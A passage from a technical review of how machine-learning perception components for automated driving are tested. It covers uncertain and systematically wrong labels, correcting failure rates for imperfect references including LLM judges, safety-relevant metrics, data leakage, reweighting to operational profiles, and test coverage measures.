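For some objects no single label is right. If 7 of 11 annotators call a shape a pedestrian and 4 call it a cyclist, Penquitt and colleagues store these proportions as a soft label, which assigns a probability to each class. They compared soft labels with expert opinion by asking three experts to rate how likely each of about 200 objects per data set was to belong to a proposed class, and sorted the ratings into "not", "maybe" and "clearly". On KITTI, an individual expert's rating fell into a different category from the three experts' average in about a quarter of cases, so some disagreement would remain however skilled the annotators were.

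How a question is put also affects the votes. Annotators who saw a proposed class for an object tended to accept it. For kitchen objects in COCO, the proposed class received 90% of their votes on average, compared with 73% from annotators who saw no proposal. A statistical correction lowered the 90% to 81%. The researchers found no such tendency on KITTI.

A tester who needs a yes-or-no label has to set a threshold. The shape with 7 votes out of 11 counts as a pedestrian at 50% but drops out of the test at 80%. The higher threshold makes the test easier if the model has trouble with the same shapes as people do. Since overlooking a real pedestrian is usually worse than braking for something else, a cautious tester would report recall at both thresholds and require the model to meet its target at the lower one.

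Soft labels can also be used to compare a model's confidence with human uncertainty. Across the detectors and data sets that Penquitt and colleagues tested, average precision had practically no correlation with how closely the model's class probabilities matched the annotators' votes. High average precision is therefore no reason to expect a detector to be unsure about the same objects that people are unsure about. These soft labels capture uncertainty about an object's class but not its position.

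### When the reference instrument is wrong

Annotators usually label objects in three dimensions by fitting boxes to LiDAR points. The points often cover only one side of a car, so its length is partly a guess. In *Labels Are Not Perfect*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2020) replaced each box with a spread of boxes that could plausibly have produced the recorded points. They then proposed a measure of overlap that accounts for this spread. Their method assumes that annotators' boxes are right on average.

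*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption fails for moving vehicles in the data it examined. A rotating LiDAR takes about 100 milliseconds per scan, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres. The label should give the car's position at one fixed moment, but annotators had fitted the box to where the car was when the laser hit it.

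The researchers corrected the boxes in ten sequences from each of three data sets by requiring every vehicle to follow a path that was physically possible and matched the timed laser points. Some original boxes were misplaced by up to 2.5 metres, mostly along the direction of travel. The error grew with speed and was as large for nearby vehicles as for distant ones. In one of the data sets, Argoverse 2, boxes tended to lie too far forward, so the gap to a car driving ahead would look longer than it was.

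To test how such errors affect a benchmark, they randomly shifted the labels in Argoverse 2's validation set by similar amounts. A leading detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a larger drop than its 2.3-point lead over its predecessor. The experiment probably overstates the effect on a typical scene, because the error sizes came from the ten sequences with the fastest traffic. It also didn't test consistent errors, which can hide a model's mistakes instead of lowering its score. A model that has learned a constant forward shift from its training labels will agree with equally shifted test labels, even though both are wrong about the gap.

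A second instrument can expose errors of this kind only if it is independent of the first. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the most common practice is to label data from the sensors under test. A pedestrian hidden from the car's sensors behind a van is then missing from the reference as well, and comparing the sensors with that reference cannot reveal that one is badly mounted. A drone or a roadside camera would provide a separate view, and in a simulator the exact positions are known.

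### Correcting the count for an imperfect reference

If the error rates of the reference are known, a tester can correct the measured failure rate. Let $p$ be the true failure rate and $q$ the rate that the test records. The sensitivity $Se$ is the probability that the test records a real failure as a failure, and the specificity $Sp$ is the probability that it records a real success as a success. Recorded failures are then a mixture of real ones and mistaken ones:

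$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after two researchers who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. Suppose a test records a failure rate of 0.003, with $Se=0.95$ and $Sp=0.999$. The corrected rate is 0.002/0.949, or about 0.0021. In 100,000 inputs, about 200 of the 300 recorded failures would be real and 100 would be errors, and roughly 10 more real failures would have gone unrecorded.

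When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends very strongly on the specificity. If $Sp$ is 0.998, the corrected rate falls to about 0.0011, and if it is 0.9995, the rate rises to about 0.0026. At 0.997 the rate reaches zero, since mistaken labels alone would explain every recorded failure. Estimating a specificity near 0.999 to within 0.0004 at 95% confidence would take about 25,000 carefully checked successes. Re-examining the 300 recorded failures and discarding the mistaken ones takes much less work and removes the need to know the specificity.

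The sensitivity is harder to obtain, and it is easy to confuse with the quality of the annotation. In the example with 1,000 pedestrians, the annotator labelled 90% of them, but the test recorded only 90 of the model's 160 real misses, so its sensitivity to failures was 56%. The recorded misses are 9% of all pedestrians, and dividing by 0.56 gives the true miss rate of 16%. Dividing by the annotator's 90% instead would give 10%.

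### Auditing apparent passes

Experts can find unrecorded failures directly by checking a random sample of apparent passes, the inputs that the model seems to have handled correctly. If they check $m$ apparent passes and find no failures, the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of about $3/m$, at 95% confidence, on the share of unrecorded failures among all apparent passes.

Suppose reviewers confirm 200 of the 300 recorded failures, then check 3,000 of the 99,700 apparent passes and find no failures among them. Up to 0.1% of all the apparent passes, or about 100 inputs, could still be failures. If the reviewers had found one failure in the sample, that upper limit would be about 160.

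The 100,000 inputs are only a sample, so a claim about the failure rate in operation needs two upper bounds, one for confirmed failures and one for hidden failures. Giving each bound an error probability of 2.5% keeps the total at or below 5%. The rate of confirmed failures is then at most 0.23% and the rate of hidden failures at most 0.12%, for a combined rate of at most 0.35%. The expected rate of hidden failures may be much lower, but a safety budget that has to hold in the worst case must include the full 0.12%.

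Audits therefore have the same limit as tests. A bound of one in a million again takes about 3 million checks, and few projects can afford to have experts do that many. Sampling more heavily from fog, darkness and long distances makes an audit more efficient, provided that samples are chosen at random within each group and the result weights each group by its actual share. Auditors also need better information than the first annotator had, such as the neighbouring video frames or a second sensor. Otherwise they will tend to overlook the same people, and an audit that finds no errors will be weak evidence that the labels are correct.

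### Language models as the reference

Researchers have recently begun applying the same correction to tests in which a large language model, called a judge, decides whether another model's answers are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the judge's error rates from a set of answers that humans have also graded, then uses them in the Rogan–Gladen formula. In one example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Without correction, this judge overstates a model's accuracy if the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it if the true accuracy is above 75%.

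In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 human-graded ones, the usual 95% confidence interval almost never contained the true accuracy. An interval that also allowed for uncertainty about the judge's error rates contained it about 95% of the time.

Human graders could instead spend their time grading test answers directly. Lee and colleagues work out when using the judge gives a more precise result for the same human effort. If the judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, it has to be correct at least 85% of the time even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are right. They tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between pairs of answers. None met the condition, although the stronger ones came closer. One judge did meet it on an easier benchmark. The condition is far harder to meet when failures are rare. With a failure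 rate of 0.3%, the same formula requires a judge that is right about 99.7% of the time, so its error rate must be no higher than the failure rate it is used to measure.

Lee and colleagues prefer this correction to prediction-powered inference, a method that adds the judge's average error on the human-graded answers to its raw score. Their estimate remains valid when the share of correct answers differs between the human-graded set and the test set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that these error rates can differ greatly from one tested model to another. With the same judge, the denominator $Se+Sp-1$ was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's on biology questions from an exam-style benchmark. A value of zero would mean the judge did no better than chance.

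Because the formula divides by this quantity, a small value magnifies every error in the calibration. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the biology comparison ranked the wrong model higher, with high confidence. In a simulation with a large difference in error rates, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw scores. Fiedler therefore recommends checking the judge separately on each model's answers before using the same calibration for both.

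The result also applies to human labels for perception models. An annotation team's sensitivity to failures depends on which objects the detector misses, so a sensitivity estimated for one detector may be wrong for its successor. If the new version differs mainly by missing more small and distant people, a smaller share of its failures will show up in the test, and the old correction will make it look safer than it is.

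### Whether the score measures danger

Even with perfect labels, a test needs a rule for deciding when a detection counts. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. As Feng and colleagues note, the KITTI benchmark requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars. If a predicted box of the right size is shifted lengthwise by a distance $d$ from a car of length $L$, the overlap is

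$$\text{IoU}=\frac{L-d}{L+d}$$

For a car 4 metres long, the IoU limit of 0.7 allows a shift of about 0.7 metres, so the score is sensitive to label errors of the size that Justo Miro and colleagues found. If the label is a metre out of place, a perfect detection has an IoU of only 0.6 and counts as a miss.

The formula also gives the same value whichever way the box is shifted. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe two predictions with equal IoU for a truck ahead. One places the truck too near, which may cause unnecessary braking, and the other places it too far away, which could lead to a collision. Their alternative score depends on whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and whether the box's near side is no farther away than the object's near side.

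In driving simulations, a combination of this score and a standard benchmark score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.699 for mean average precision. The exact figures may not hold for another car, because the researchers were testing a score they had designed themselves and the collisions also depended on the simulated vehicle's planning software. But the results do show that average precision leaves out much of what determines whether a detector's errors cause crashes.

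Averages over objects have a similar weakness. *EPSM* (2025) describes a car approaching an intersection while its perception system fails to detect the one vehicle on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the system detects most of the other objects. In a street scene from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), precision is 100% and recall is 5 out of 9, but the paper's proposed safety score is zero because one of the missed objects is a cyclist in danger. Both examples are single scenes that illustrate a metric, so they don't show how often the standard scores are misleading.

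A test can also err in the opposite direction by counting harmless misses. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) questions whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames has failed at all. It has not failed in Salay and colleagues' example, where a crash requires at least fourteen consecutive misses. They define patterns of misperception, such as a miss within 20 metres, so that the safety argument counts only the hazardous ones. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same example but treats every miss inside a region ahead of the car as hazardous, even though the tracking software would compensate for a single miss. That rule is simpler to check and more cautious, but it would reject some detectors that are good enough.

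As with Pai's airfield signs, recall per frame can be the same whether misses are scattered or occur in long runs. Suppose a car meets 100 pedestrians and records each in 60 frames, and the detector misses 300 of the 6,000 views, so its recall per frame is 95%. If it misses each pedestrian in three separate frames, the tracking software can follow all of them. If it misses five pedestrians in all 60 frames, the car never reacts to those five. Recall per encounter, the share of pedestrians the detector finds in time, is 100% in the first case and 95% in the second.

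The definition has to include "in time", or a pedestrian whom the detector first detects in the last frame before impact would count as found. At 50 km/h, with half a second's delay and firm braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 21 metres to stop, so a useful requirement would specify that the tracking software has confirmed the pedestrian before the car is that close. The metric again depends on the labels. If annotators label people only once they are easy to see, for example at 15 metres, a detector that first responds at 15 metres will have perfect recall per frame, although the car can no longer stop before reaching the pedestrian.

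## What happens when the test data do not match the conditions of use?

Even with correct labels and a suitable score, a test measures only how often the component fails on the inputs collected for the test. If these differ systematically from the inputs the component receives in use, the measured failure rate is biased, and collecting more data of the same kind will not correct the bias. This dataset bias has four main causes, and each needs a different remedy.

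| Cause | What is wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Selective collection | The recorded cases of a condition are easier or harder than typical ones | New data, chosen at random within the condition |
| Wrong proportions | Known conditions are more or less common in the test than in use | Reweighting |
| Change over time | Conditions or failure rates have shifted since the test | A new profile or a new test |
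| Incidental cues and leakage | The model gets help in the test that it will not have in use | Separating training and test data by patient, place or time |

A test set with too few night drives has the wrong proportions. If all the night drives took place on well-lit streets, the problem is selective collection, and adjusting the proportions cannot show how the detector performs on dark roads. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a data set with no night images for a car that will drive at night.

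Engineers can also select test cases deliberately. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, recommend adding difficult cases to a test set and keeping those that lower the measured performance. The resulting test is for debugging, and engineers can use its failure rate to estimate the rate in use only if they know how often each kind of added case occurs in practice.

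### A driving benchmark on familiar streets

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured its effect in NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for models that turn sensor data directly into a planned path. They found that 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They then re-split the recordings so that training and test drives covered separate areas, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%.

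The researchers trained four models on each version of the data and compared them on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. The original training set often included the same place recorded on another drive, but the new one did not. The benchmark's score runs from 0 to 100.

| Model | Trained on original version | Trained on separate areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | −6.1 |
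| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | −1.5 |

Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion, so it cannot recognise a place. Its small drop in score indicates how much of the difference comes from the changed mix of training data. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. Elsewhere it was 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. The model also drew the road almost as accurately where no camera could see it as where the view was clear.

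The average score understates how much this matters for safety. Without its memory of the place, DiffusionDrive failed completely, scoring zero, in 10.6% of scenes, up from 5.4%, while its average in the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points.

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a model's camera images with memories of earlier drives at the same location. Although the model could not see the current traffic, it matched or beat leading methods on NAVSIM, but it did much worse on two other benchmarks. According to Poh and colleagues, Löwens and colleagues still thought memorised locations were unlikely to explain good driving scores, because training DrivoR without data from Pittsburgh did not make it do worse on partly re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models on the original recordings, and both lost about 11 points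 in Pittsburgh and less than one point in other cities. Neither result shows what would happen under the other experiment's conditions, since both the models and the scenes were different.

Whether familiarity biases a test depends on the intended use. A robotaxi that will only drive on streets from its training data may legitimately benefit from having learned them, at least until roadworks change the layout. For a car that customers can drive anywhere, the relevant score is the one on unfamiliar streets.

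Overlap does not always raise scores. In *BhopalMLS* (2026), a data set of laser scans from an Indian city, 306 test scenes overlapped with training scenes and 180 did not. On the scenes without overlap, models scored on average 0.33 percentage points higher when distinguishing 12 classes of object and 0.08 points lower when distinguishing 21. However, most of the scenes without overlap came from one route and most of the overlapping scenes from another, so a difference in difficulty between the routes could have hidden some inflation of the scores.

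### Medical models after the test

*Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* (2026) describes a medical case with two causes of bias. The case concerns a model developed to detect 15 diseases in photographs of the back of the eye. On the internal test, its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a diseased case above a healthy one, was between 0.95 and 0.99. In a first clinical evaluation of 68 cases, the model was right in only 64.7% of them.

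The researchers had divided the data by image, so photographs of the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. When they divided the data by patient instead, the average AUC fell slightly, from 0.976 to 0.934, but the F1 score averaged over the diseases fell from 0.931 to 0.623.

Some of that fall may come from the different mix of diseases in the new test set. Normal images also made up only 21% of the internal test set, compared with 51% of the clinical cases. Because the study had only 68 clinical cases, the true clinical accuracy could be from about 52% to 76%. The study therefore shows that the internal test was too easy, but not by exactly how much.

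The effect of leakage is clearer when only the split between training and test data changes. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, describes an experiment by Yagis and colleagues on brain scans. Accuracy was 94% when slices of one person's scan could appear in both the training and test sets, and 66% when each person's slices stayed in one set.

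A model can also lose accuracy after a sound test because the conditions around it change. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems in one healthcare organisation that were not retrained or adjusted during the study. The systems did not maintain the performance they had shown at validation. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies, tended to deteriorate before the ability to rank patients by risk did. The decline was more closely associated with missing or late input data than with changes in the patient population. The study was observational and covered only four systems, so it cannot prove that the data problems caused the decline.

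*High Time for Pathology AI* cites a broader study in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and data set, but notes that this is not the share of pathology tools that will deteriorate. Monitoring can reveal some changes early. Missing inputs, for example, are visible at once, even though the correct diagnosis may take months to arrive.

### Reweighting by condition

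Wrong proportions are the one cause of bias that arithmetic can repair. Let $w_i$ be the share of use that falls in condition $i$, and $p_i$ the component's failure rate in that condition. If the conditions do not overlap and together cover all use, the overall failure rate is

$$p=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

A plain test result uses the same failure rates but weights them by the conditions' shares of the test, $v_i$. Suppose 95% of the tests took place by day and 5% at night, while the car will do 70% of its driving by day and 30% at night. If the detector fails on 0.1% of inputs by day and 1% at night, the two results are:

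$$\text{test: } 0.95\times0.001+0.05\times0.01=0.00145$$

$$\text{operation: } 0.70\times0.001+0.30\times0.01=0.0037$$

The detector will therefore fail about two and a half times as often in use as in the test. Engineers can correct the result by weighting each test input by $w_i/v_i$, which is 0.74 for a day image and 6 for a night image. This correction assumes that the failure rate within each condition is the same in the test as in use.

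### The cost in precision

Reweighting makes the result depend heavily on a small number of night images. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\sum_i w_i^2/v_i}$$

The denominator is $0.49/0.95+0.09/0.05\approx2.32$, so the effective sample size for 100,000 tests is about 43,000. This formula assumes that results are equally variable in every condition, but in the example most failures happen at night, where there are only 5,000 tests. When the variance is calculated from the actual failure rates, the reweighted result is only as precise as one from about 20,000 tests run in the proportions found in use.

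If no failures occur in the test, the largest weight determines the upper bound on the failure rate. With 5,000 night inputs, the night failure rate could still be as high as 3/5,000, or 0.0006, at 95% confidence. Night driving makes up 30% of use, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.8×10⁻⁴. If 100,000 inputs matched the proportions in use and produced no failures, the upper bound would be 3×10⁻⁵, six times lower.

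Engineers who can choose the mix of test conditions in advance may get a more precise estimate by departing from the operational proportions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that testers can sample failure-prone cases more often and correct for this afterwards. With the failure rates in the example, running about 57% of the tests at night gives the most precise estimate. After reweighting, 100,000 tests split this way give an estimate as precise as about 136,000 tests in operational proportions. To get this gain, engineers need a rough idea of the failure rates beforehand. If they expect no failures in any condition, the operational proportions give the lowest upper bound on the failure rate.

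### When the weights are uncertain

The operational profile is itself an estimate. In the example, the overall failure rate is $0.001+0.009\,w$, where $w$ is the share of driving done at night, so each additional percentage point of night driving adds 0.00009 to it.

If the 30% comes from a random sample of 1,000 independent trips, its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, which contributes a standard error of 0.00013 to the failure rate. The limited number of failures in the test contributes 0.00043. Because the squares of independent standard errors add, the total is 0.00045, so sampling error in the weights hardly matters here.

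A profile from the wrong fleet matters much more. For a fleet that does 60% of its driving at night, the failure rate is 0.0064, and a larger sample of trips from the first fleet would not show this. Zhao gives an example from language models: GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user would get about 87% correct answers with nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second, but about 73% with equal numbers of each.

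When nobody can justify exact weights, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles and requiring the safety claim to hold for the worst one. If night driving could make up between 25% and 40% of use, the claim must allow for a failure rate of 0.0046. The National Academies similarly propose benchmarks that require a component to keep risk below a limit for every scenario distribution in a range, but note that models designed to be robust in this way can be very conservative and perform poorly.

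### Conditions without any tests

Reweighting cannot supply a failure rate for a condition that has no data. Without other evidence, the only certain limit is that the component fails every time. If untested conditions make up a share $w_u$ of use, then

$$p\;\le\;\sum_{\text{tested}} w_i\,p_i+w_u$$

A condition that makes up 0.1% of use can raise the failure rate by as much as 0.001. If the safety target is a failure rate of 0.0005, tests in other conditions cannot show that the component meets it, however many are run.

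Even a few tests in the missing condition help a great deal. If thirty independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate in that condition is below 9.5% at 95% confidence, which reduces the possible contribution from 0.001 to about 0.0001. The maker can instead exclude the condition from the operating domain, but then the car needs a reliable way to recognise it and stop driving. The safety calculation also needs a separate allowance for inputs from outside the operating domain.

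The bound requires a value for $w_u$. For a known condition such as snow, weather records can provide one. Conditions that nobody thought of also make up a share of use, and engineers have to estimate that share by other means.

### Factors that nobody recorded

The estimated failure rate for a condition can be misleading, even with plenty of data, if an unrecorded factor affects failures within that condition. Suppose all 5,000 night images come from lit streets, where the detector fails on 1% of inputs, but half of night driving takes place on unlit roads, where it fails on 5%. The true night failure rate is 3%, and the overall rate is $0.0007+0.3\times0.03=0.0097$. Reweighting the test results by day and night still gives 0.0037.

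If the images had been labelled for street lighting, it would have been obvious that none showed unlit roads. Without those labels, the gap does not show in the data. The changes in Kopanitsa's clinical systems pose the same problem, because correcting for patients' age or illness would not account for laboratory results that began to arrive late.

A partial check is to compare failure rates under the same condition in different cars, cities or hospitals. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, some unrecorded factor probably matters. Similar rates are weaker evidence that no such factor matters, since all the sources may lack the same cases.

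### A model built from small cells

Dong and colleagues take reweighting much further. Instead of a few named conditions, their reliability model divides the input space into very small cells. Dong and colleagues write the probability of misclassification per random input, $\lambda$, as

$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

where $\text{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the failure rate inside that cell. They illustrate the method with points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. The calculation has four steps:

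1. **Divide the space.** The researchers estimate how close together points of different classes can lie and make the cells smaller than that, so that each cell should have only one correct label. In the example, this gives 250 × 250 cells.
2. **Estimate how often each cell occurs.** Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump around every recorded point and adds up the bumps. The height at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, approximates its probability. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the data shows how uncertain this probability is.
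3. **Estimate the failure rate in each cell.** The researchers run the model on random points in the cell and count disagreements with the cell's label. If the cell contains no recorded point, the model's own majority answer serves as the label. If it contains points of both classes, they assume that the model always fails there.
4. **Add up the products.** The expected failure probability is the sum of the estimated cell probabilities times the estimated failure rates. Assuming that all these estimates are independent, the variance is

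$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda]=\sum_i\Big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\text{Op}_i]+\mathbb{E}[\text{Op}_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]+\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]\,\mathbb{V}[\text{Op}_i]\Big)$$

The first term comes from uncertainty about the profile, the second from uncertainty about the failure rates, and the third from the product of the two uncertainties. An upper confidence bound is the mean plus a multiple of the square root of this variance.

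In the example, the method gives a failure probability of 0.49%, although the classifier's ordinary test error was 1.8%. Dong and colleagues interpret such a gap as a sign that the classifier is robust to small changes. But if the test points were drawn from the operational profile, the test error directly estimates the same probability, and the two figures should agree. One possible reason for the low result is that the method labels empty cells by the classifier's own majority vote, so a classifier that is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell is counted as correct there.

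The published 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899% also seems too close to the estimate of 0.4891%. It matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the published variance of 0.000004, but the formula uses the square root of the variance. Unless 0.000004 is a standard deviation, the bound should be about 0.88%.

### From points to images

Images have too many dimensions for this procedure. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and dividing the range of each into two parts would produce more than 10^924 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress each image to a few numbers, 8 or 16 in their benchmark experiments, and estimate the operational profile in that smaller space. They then test small regions around a random selection of the recorded images and average the failure rates, weighting each region by its estimated probability.

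| Data and training | Ordinary test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, normal | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Small colour photographs, normal | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Small colour photographs, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

Adversarial training uses images altered to mislead the model. For the photographs, it nearly doubled the ordinary test error but reduced the estimated failure probability by more than two thirds, because the model became much less sensitive to small changes. Which model is safer depends on how often such changes occur in use. The estimation method assumes they are spread evenly within each region.

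The weighting appears to count frequency twice. If the recorded images follow the operational profile, the random selection already contains more of the common kinds, and a plain average would be correct. Suppose 90% of inputs fall in one region, where the model never fails, and 10% in another of equal size, where it fails 10% of the time. The true failure rate is 1%, but weighting a representative sample by the regions' probabilities gives 0.12%. This could help explain why the estimate for digits is so far below the test error.

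Dong and colleagues also applied the method to three systems. The first was an underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and a docking cage, in a simulated water tank. Adversarial training lowered its estimated failure probability. The second was a real ground robot that recognised five traffic signs. The same training reduced its average precision on the test set from 0.99 to 0.80, and the researchers warn that a loss this large can make the system less reliable overall. The third system predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The method agreed with a direct estimate from 100,000 random samples, but the model has only 11 inputs, so this agreement does not validate the method for images.

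Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are hard to justify in practice. Developers often collect equal numbers of each class, so the data may not follow the operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), which introduced the first version of the model, notes that ordinary accuracy testing also assumes the data follow this profile. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data or adding simulated cases with the help of expert knowledge. They list as unsolved problems how to learn a profile from sparse data in many dimensions, how to find correct labels for new inputs, and how inputs are distributed within a small region. In the version for images, every region surrounds a recorded image, so a condition that nobody recorded has no region and adds nothing to the estimated failure probability.

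## How is test coverage measured, and how much of the operating domain remains unseen?

Test results don't include failures in conditions that were never tested, so engineers need to know which conditions their tests covered. Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions, combinations or model states that occur at least once in the tests. It doesn't measure whether the component passed. In the driving test by Herd and colleagues, trucks in fog at night count as covered because one such truck appeared, although the detector missed it.

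### Combinations of road conditions

Herd and Burton give an example of an operating domain with seven attributes, adapted from an earlier paper:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | morning, day, evening, night | 4 |
| Haze or fog | no, yes | 2 |
| Street condition | dry, wet, icy, snow, broken | 5 |
| Sky | cloudy, clear, no sky | 3 |
| Rain | no, yes | 2 |
| Reflection on road | no, yes | 2 |
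| Shadow on road | no, yes | 2 |

A scene has one value for each attribute, so there are 4 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 960 possible combinations. Few test sets contain them all, and testers usually settle for smaller groups of values. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as the number of combinations of $t$ attributes' values that a test set contains, divided by the number possible. If attribute $i$ has $v_i$ values, the number of possible pairs is

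$$\sum_{i<j} v_i v_j=\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2-\sum_i v_i^2}{2}=\frac{20^2-66}{2}=167$$

Each scene contains 21 pairs, so a small test set can cover many of them. Twenty carefully chosen scenes can cover all 167 pairs. This is the minimum, because the five street conditions and four times of day form 20 pairs that each need a separate scene.

| Level of coverage | Possible combinations | Fewest scenes that cover them all |
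|---|---|---|
| Single values | 20 | 5 |
| Pairs | 167 | 20 |
| Triples | 756 | at least 60 |
| All seven attributes | 960 | 960 |

Complete pair coverage can therefore leave 940 of the 960 combinations, or 98%, untested. Of the 20 scenes, only one has a wet road in the evening, and it may not include reflections. If the detector fails only when a wet road, evening and reflections occur together, the test may miss the failure. A covered pair may also have been tested only once. A stricter rule could require 30 failure-free scenes for each pair, which would take at least 600 scenes.

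Some researchers try to predict the results for larger combinations instead of testing them. *TestifAI* (2026) uses results for pairs of image or text disturbances to estimate how a model will perform when three or four coincide. Its aggregate estimation error was below 7% on five benchmarks. Such estimates can help engineers decide what to test next, but an error of several per cent is far too large to show that a component meets a limit of one failure in 500. Predictions from pairs are also least reliable for failures that appear only when three conditions coincide.

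### Impossible and missing conditions

Some combinations on such a list can't occur. Sahu and Carlan use a tool that suggests which new scenes would raise coverage most. They say engineers would have to check whether suggestions such as sunny weather with snow and a rainbow are plausible.

Counting impossible combinations makes coverage look worse than it is. If rain never fell from a clear sky or onto a dry road, 224 of the 960 combinations would be impossible, as would two of the 167 pairs. A test set containing every possible combination would then cover only 77% of the original combinations but 99% of the original pairs. Engineers can correct this by removing the impossible cases from the totals.

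Removing a case from the total also raises the coverage score, so a wrong removal conceals a gap. Rain sometimes falls while the sun shines, and low sun on a wet road causes glare that a camera handles badly. An engineer who ruled out rain under a clear sky would delete some of these scenes from the test plan. Sahu and Carlan would screen suggestions by how hard the data are to acquire as well as by how likely the scene is. Difficulty is a good reason to postpone a test, but the case should stay in the total because being hard to record doesn't make a scene safer.

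Omitted attributes, by contrast, make coverage look too high. The list above does not include street lighting. Suppose a test set covers all 167 pairs, but every scene comes from a lit street. Adding lighting as an eighth attribute with two values creates 40 new pairs, of which the test set contains 20. Its pair coverage drops from 100% to 187/207, or about 90%, and its coverage of full combinations halves, although the data have not changed. In practice, the choice of attributes often depends on which labels are available. Sahu and Carlan note that a realistic operating domain for their stop-sign detector would include the age and condition of the signs, but the public data set they used limited them to fewer factors.

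Coverage is also an inadequate measure of risk because it weights every combination equally. Weighting known conditions by their frequency corrects this only for conditions that have test results.

### Coverage inside the network

A different approach does without a list of road conditions and looks at the network itself. Testers of ordinary software measure which lines of code their tests have run, since a test cannot expose a bug in a line that it never runs. In 2017 the developers of a testing tool called DeepXplore transferred the idea to neural networks. Their neuron coverage is the share of neurons, the network's basic computing units, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Later measures differ mainly in what they count:

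| Measure | What the tests have to reach |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | An output above the threshold, for each neuron |
| K-multisection coverage | Every section of each neuron's normal output range |
| Boundary coverage | Outputs outside each neuron's normal range |
| Surprise coverage | Different degrees of distance from the network's responses to its training data |
| Neural Coverage (NLC) | No fixed goal; the score grows with the spread and correlation of outputs in each layer |

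A neuron doesn't have a separate role the way a line of code does, and critics soon doubted the analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage. By 2020 they had shown that increasing neuron coverage could make test inputs less natural and could even coincide with finding fewer faults. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, also reports only a weak correlation between coverage and a model's robustness. The dispute about the original measure has largely ended, and recent experiments concern its successors.

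Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined NLC, a coverage measure that its developers had presented in 2023 as the only one to satisfy eight design requirements. They point out that the score can fall when testers add tests. If a neuron's outputs on two inputs are +10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger test set exercises everything the smaller one did. NLC's developers avoided this by ignoring inputs that lower the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the inputs. If the outputs of ±5 come first, the score rises from 25 to 62.5, but if those of ±10 come first, it stays at 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest. The last layer also supplied over 89%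 of the total in every case, so the score depended little on the rest of the network.

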